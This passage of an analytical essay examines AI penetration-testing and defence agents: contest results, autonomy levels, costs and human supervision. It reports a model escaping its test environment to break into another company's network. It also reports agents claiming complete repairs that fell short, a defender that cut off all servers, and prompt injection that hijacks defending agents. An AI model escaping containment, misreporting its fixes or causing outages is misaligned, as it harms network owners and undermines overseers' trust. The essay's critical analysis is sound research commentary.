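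The two teams in a match also faced the same flaws, so 46 deployments provide less evidence than 46 independent trials. If each match counts as one observation, the p-value for the patching result rises from 0.019 to between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the test, which is still significant, but only narrowly.

### Does the experiment refute the case for an attacker advantage?

Guo and colleagues argue that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can fail many times with little consequence, but every missed intrusion harms a defender, as does every false alarm that stops legitimate work. AI gives attackers the scale they want but often lacks the reliability defenders need. Many organisations are slow to repair their systems, and some old systems are never repaired. Most defensive tools can also be used for attacks. The team thinks the balance may shift towards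 defenders in the longer run.

Balassone and colleagues offer their results as a counterpoint to the attacker-advantage argument, but say the results may not apply outside such contests. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues omit this caveat and write that Balassone and colleagues "empirically refute" the argument.

Balassone and colleagues' experiment does not settle which side gains more from AI, because both sides had AI in every match. A test would need matches with and without it. The contest also left out most of the conditions the argument relies on, since each attacker had one target and each defender had one machine to repair, with no approvals or customers to wait for. The researchers acknowledge that their contest has no direct equivalent of slow real-world patching.

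Guo and Potter's team has not proved its case either, since much of it is reasoning about incentives. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) includes asymmetries that favour each side. Attackers choose the target and the moment, but they have to get through every layer of defence, and defenders outnumber them.

Mayoral-Vilches doesn't need the refutation to make his case. If AI favours attackers, defenders have even more reason to look for help.

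### Do agents improve defence?

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an attacking agent first with no defender and then with AI defenders, a comparison that the contest lacked. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and attacked cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate an organisation's systems.

| Network | No defender | One machine guarded | All machines guarded |
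|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags taken | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags taken | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Running a single Claude agent with control of all 30 machines cost $1.31 in model fees. In a military exercise from the training company CYBER RANGES, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one.

According to the abstract, defending agents cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%, but in the paper's own results, attackers still took 60 to 70% of the flags when an agent guarded one machine. When alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics, defended a business network, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The agent had locked itself out and failed to change the passwords.

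Defenders also had the advantage of administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network, and in the CYBER RANGES exercises they had a 30-minute head start. On the 30-machine network, the agents that stopped every attack did so by making all the servers unreachable. The flag count doesn't reflect this outage, which would have ruined their score in the Attack/Defense contest.

These tests compared the agents with having no defender at all. An administrator or an ordinary script with the same access could have done much of what the agents did, such as restricting logins and closing connections. The study therefore does not show that agents outperform competent people. Its result is still encouraging for a small firm with no security staff, whose realistic alternative is no defender.

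Tests by outsiders are less favourable to defence. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in five software environments, using flaws with no published solutions. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In a separate experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns, and the attacker could read each repair before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

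That score exaggerates the attacker's strength, because a repair that broke the program also counted as an attacker win. The 117 rounds are also not independent trials, because they continued the same sessions. But the experiment shows why blocking one attack is not enough. In 92 of 524 test intervals, another attack worked after the defender had stopped the original one.

Results also depend on the software around the model (the framework). Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that performance in Attack/Defense contests varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on which model was paired with which framework. Results from a single pairing therefore cannot show whether AI favours attack or defence.

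### Can small organisations use what agents find?

Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. Guo and colleagues expect defenders with few resources to gain little at first, because repairs take labour and expertise. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues partly agree, writing in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* that AI can map weaknesses "faster than organizations can process findings". Sometimes the owner can't fix the flaw at all. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the robot researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

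Agents could make the repairs too, but their work would need checking. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose defensive agents for robots that would write, check and install patches as threats appear. In the Attack/Defense contest, services did not stay fully available in 14 of the 25 deployments where an agent patched something. Heldt and colleagues examined 12 cases in which an agent claimed a complete repair of a non-public flaw, and 9 of those repairs earned less than full marks. A bank's security team can check such claims, but a small firm without one would have to trust the agent.

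### Can an attacker hijack the defending agent?

Prompt injection also endangers defending agents, because they have to read log entries, files and web traffic that an intruder can tamper with. If the injection succeeds, the intruder gains the agent's powers. Mayoral-Vilches and Per Mannermaa Rynning demonstrated this kind of hijacking in *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*.

CAI's filters are one defence against hijacking, and human approval for risky actions is another. But approval takes time, and the case for agents was that people are too slow. Giving each agent narrower powers would limit the damage without that delay. On the 30-machine network, 30 separate agents kept the attacker out just as well as one agent in charge of everything, and hijacking one of them would probably expose only one machine. With Claude, the 30 agents cost $63, compared with $1.31 for the single agent.

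### Do the agents have to be open source?

Even if defenders need agents, proprietary ones might be enough. Alias Robotics' own experiments suggest this, because the framework was open but the models were not. The contest ran on Claude, and the cyber ranges ran on Claude and alias2-mini. According to El Español's *Ejércitos de agentes autónomos* (2026), the consultancy Accenture, which also sells defence, backs semi-autonomous defence centres whose agents contain incidents in seconds. Both companies have a commercial interest in saying that human teams are too slow, but a buyer persuaded by that argument could choose either one.

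Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, accept most of the argument but reject its last step. They consider AI-driven attacks inevitable and want defenders to build agents that can hack, but they would keep those agents in audited, isolated cyber ranges and release them in stages according to measured ability. What the agents learned there would help to train defence-only agents, which organisations could release safely.

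This plan has a weakness that its authors partly concede, since they say access controls fail once capable models are widely available. A small firm would also have to wait for someone else to build the defensive agent. Still, the plan shows that one can believe defenders need offensive AI and oppose giving it to everyone.

Open source has advantages for defenders, but they are narrower than the argument suggests. Running an agent on one's own machines keeps sensitive data in-house, but alias2-mini is designed for that and is not open. A free tool saves money, and Balassone and colleagues recommend CAI to industry as "an open-source, rapidly deployable framework", but its free licence excludes commercial work. The better reason to choose open source is that defenders can inspect the code. A company about to give an agent control of all its machines should want to know exactly what the software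 does, although a proprietary supplier could also let customers read the code under contract.

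## What would AI agents leave for security professionals to do?

In April 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made two forecasts for 2028. The first is that most cybersecurity actions will be autonomous, "with humans teleoperating" (a robotics term for controlling a machine from a distance). The second is that AI testing tools will outnumber human pentesters in mainstream security operations. They cite "current trends and adoption rates" for the forecast about tools but show no calculation for either.

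Both predictions could come true without changing the profession much. An agent can run thousands of commands an hour, so agents could perform most "actions" while people still made every important decision. Tools could easily outnumber pentesters if every running copy counts as a tool. Which decisions people would keep matters more for the profession.

### Six levels of autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches addresses this question in his single-author paper *The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (2025). An automated system carries out predefined tasks, like a factory robot repeating the same weld. An autonomous one adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. He sets out six levels between the two, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars.

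| Level | Name | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | None in practice |
| 1 | Manual | Carries out single commands; a person makes every decision | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Suggests a plan; a person carries it out | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Runs whole attacks in well-defined situations; people handle unusual cases, check findings and plan repairs | AutoPT, VulnBot |
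| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Plans, scans, exploits and proposes repairs with minimal help, under supervision | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | Handles every task in all conditions without people | None |

The table puts CAI at Level 4, but in the text Mayoral-Vilches writes only that it "aims for" that level and calls it semi-autonomous in practice. He also says a system that needs a person's click to continue is at most Level 3. By that rule, a pentester who approves each risky command runs CAI at Level 3, while one who only watches and can interrupt may be running it at Level 4, so the level depends on how people use the tool as well as on the software. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the forecast of "autonomous" actions by 2028, since a machine that a person operates remotely is not autonomous in this sense.

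Mayoral-Vilches considers imprecise labels dangerous. If a seller calls an automated tool autonomous, a customer may conclude that nobody needs to watch it. The tool then meets a case it cannot handle, and attackers look for such cases. The reasoning is plausible, but he names no company that cut its oversight because of a label.

### XBOW and "no human input"

His main example is XBOW, an AI pentester that reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025. *The Road to Top 1*, the company's announcement, describes the product as "fully autonomous" and says it "requires no human input". But it also reports that XBOW's security team reviewed the nearly 1,060 reports before submitting them. Staff also helped work out which targets each bounty programme allowed, and one programme removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners.

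Mayoral-Vilches concludes that people had to review XBOW's findings to filter out the AI's mistakes. XBOW says the review was required by HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The company does not report how many findings its reviewers held back, which would show whether the agent needed them. Its founder, Oege de Moor, put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* (2025). The review probably caught some errors, but that doesn't prove the agent could not have worked without it.

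The complaint about marketing has better support. XBOW claims that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. But by its own count, the owners had resolved or triaged 433 submissions, while 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative and 36 were not applicable.

Mayoral-Vilches's own team has also used the word "autonomous" loosely. In the April paper, the team says Level 4 systems have "full autonomy" but also calls fully autonomous security premature. Four months after his warning, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) listed a "CAI autonomous system" among its examples.

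The label was still in use a year later. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing*, reported that the security company Cobalt sells an "Autonomous Pentest" in which human pentesters review the plans and enforce the limits of every test. Cobalt advertises their involvement, so its customers have less reason to think that the tests run unsupervised. Many professionals are wary anyway. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a survey in which over three-quarters reported that their AI scanners had missed critical flaws. A small firm with no security staff, the kind of user CAI is meant to reach, may be easier to mislead.

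### Speed and cost against human hackers

In April 2025, the evidence that agents could take over much of the work came mainly from 54 CTF challenges on which CAI was 11 times faster than the best humans. It was also 156 times cheaper, with $109 in model fees against $17,218 in labour. Both ratios depend heavily on three of the seven challenge categories.

| Category | Human time | Share of human time | CAI time |
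|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (working out how a program functions) | 116 hours | 33% | 9 minutes |
| Forensics | 113 hours | 32% | 7 minutes |
| Robotics | 84 hours | 24% | 7 minutes |
| Other four combined | 42 hours | 12% | 31 hours |

The top three categories account for 88% of the human time. In the other four, CAI was only about 1.4 times faster and 20 times cheaper. Nearly all the human time in reverse engineering comes from one "very easy" puzzle, for which the fastest human has a recorded time of almost five days and CAI 19 seconds. On the hard challenges, CAI took almost an hour longer than people.

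The cost comparison also leaves out the wages of whoever supervises CAI. If a specialist paid the same rate had watched it throughout those four categories, supervision would have cost about $1,500, and CAI would have been about 1.3 times cheaper instead of 20 times. The savings therefore depend on how many agents one person can watch at once.

The team tried this on its more realistic test, the 11 practice machines from Hack The Box. A single researcher monitored many of the attacks at once and helped when an agent got stuck. CAI beat the fastest human only once, by 20 minutes in a task of about six hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that with all 11 attacks running in parallel, CAI would finish within six hours, against 16 for the best humans. But the 16 hours is the sum of separate records, and the record holders could also have worked in parallel and finished in just over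 six hours. That would take up to 11 elite hackers, while CAI would need one supervisor.

### What newer agents can do

Those results are now out of date. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' own tests on Cybench, a set of CTF challenges used to compare models, OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 solved 5 of 33 challenges, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 solved 27.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is an independent test of ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws in ten hours and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The team tested only fully autonomous agents, so it left out CAI, which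 it classed as semi-autonomous.

People still did several things better. Two of the best version's 11 reports were invalid, whereas eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. Agents also struggled with graphical interfaces. Together the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed, so a customer who replaced a varied team with one agent would probably miss many flaws. While the agents worked, a researcher watched them constantly, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

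By 2026 agents had gone further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can now attack a real network by itself, from first reconnaissance to control of the organisation's accounts. It also describes a July incident in which a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. The consultancy sells cyber services and calls for faster investment in AI attack and defence, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, these attacks are well beyond solving puzzles, though they do not amount to Level 5, which also requires an agent to repair flaws and cope with all conditions.

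The founders of the two main bug bounty platforms said in 2025 that agents would not replace human hunters. Michiel Prins of HackerOne told CyberScoop that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact. They struggle, for example, to find flaws in a company's workflow, because that requires knowing what the workflow is for. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd said that agents do best on flaws that are easy to test for and confirm, and that discovery "isn't the hard part" of the job.

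Both men have a commercial interest in human hunters. Prins's point about impact is now weaker in one respect, because only one professional in Lin and colleagues' test scored higher than ARTEMIS for the severity of the flaws found. His workflow example is stronger, since the rules of a business are often not written in its software, and a pentester can ask the owner what customers should be able to do.

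### From doing the work to supervising it

In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the human role changing from actor to operator to supervisor. The pentester was the actor with PentestGPT and is the operator with CAI. In the last stage, the AI also chooses the strategy while a person supervises. They call the goal "cybersecurity superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually every security discipline and industry, under real conditions such as incomplete information and adaptive opponents.

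They expect AI to make security expertise cheap. Specialists used to need years of apprenticeship, but AI can now supply their knowledge at a "marginal cost approaching zero". In the same paper, however, they put the cost of running one agent on a leading model at about $5,940 a month and call continuous use unaffordable for most organisations. They report that switching between models can cut this to $119, though organisations would still have to pay the supervisor.

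They argue that supervisors need different skills: knowing what the AI can and cannot do, recognising when to step in, and keeping sight of the overall aim without following every detail. The team compares this with aviation and medicine, where automation can make the human job harder because operators must be ready to take over a system they rarely control.

### Game-theoretic guidance

The AI's move into strategy comes from a method that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present in *A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026). A language model reads the agent's log and draws a map of possible attack routes. A program then treats the map as a game in which the attacker picks a route and the defender, who cannot watch everything, decides where to look. In the original version of the game, the defender solves:

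minimise over σ the maximum over r of [1 − Σ σ(c) × P(c | r)]

Here σ(c) is the share of inspections the defender makes at point c, and P(c | r) is the probability that an attacker on route r is there. The sum is the chance of catching the attacker, so the defender minimises the chance of missing an attacker who has picked the best route. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The system then turns the result into written advice, adds it to the agent's instructions and updates it as the agent works.

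The AI version replaces the probabilities with effort scores, which the program calculates from the number of messages, the amount of text and the model fees in the agent's log. A result such as "3.5% attacker success" is therefore useful for ranking routes but does not estimate the chance of a real break-in.

The team reports that the advice raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9% over 44 tests. But the agents with the 20.0% rate also had game-theoretic advice, generated from a fixed template. Agents with no advice succeeded less often.

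| Advice | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Written from a template | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% |

With so few tests, chance could explain these differences. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.25 for the difference between the two kinds of advice and p = 0.11 for model-written advice against none. All 44 tests used the same challenge, built around one flaw from 2014. No group received model-written advice without the game theory, so the benefit may also have come from having a second model review the agent's progress. The experiment is a promising pilot, but it provides little evidence on whether agents can plan better than human experts.

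### Can people supervise an agent that out-plans them?

In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches called human oversight essential, with people providing strategic direction, ethical limits and the final check. But he and his co-authors are building an AI to do that strategic work, and they warn in the superintelligence paper that if both attackers and defenders use strategic AI, human intuition "may prove insufficient to supervise" it.

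The two positions are compatible if supervision means setting limits instead of judging every move. A manager who can't plan as well as an agent can still know that the agent has no permission to test a supplier's network, or that it must not shut down a hospital's booking system. But this supervision would not catch a bad strategy that stays within the limits.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a practical version of this approach. It says people cannot approve each action in a long chain, so developers should build in points where an agent must stop and ask, depending on how risky and reversible the next step is, and relax them only as the agent proves reliable. Other AI systems can help with the checking. In a pentest, a person might approve the target list and any step that could interrupt a service, and review the rest in batches. Under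 Mayoral-Vilches's rule, these stops would keep the agent at Level 3, so a low level can be a sensible choice. However, an agent that was reliable in tests may still fail against an opponent who is trying to mislead it.

To prepare people for the new role, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose CAI Fluency, a free training programme built around four skills:

- **Command:** deciding which tasks to give an agent and how much freedom to allow it.
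- **Communication:** explaining the goal, the context and the limits.
- **Critique:** checking the agent's findings and noticing when its performance slips.
- **Custody:** taking responsibility for what it does.

These match the supervisor's job well, but none of the guide's nine chapters evaluates the training. A simple test would be to plant errors in an agent's reports and see whether trained users catch more of them than untrained ones. The guide also presents CAI as a path to "vibe hacking", by analogy with vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and let AI write it. People who work that way often don't read the code as closely as critique requires.

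Critique is probably also the hardest of the four to teach in a course. Today's experts learned to recognise false findings by doing the routine work that agents are now taking over. If firms stop giving that work to beginners, they may have capable supervisors in 2028 but struggle to replace them later.
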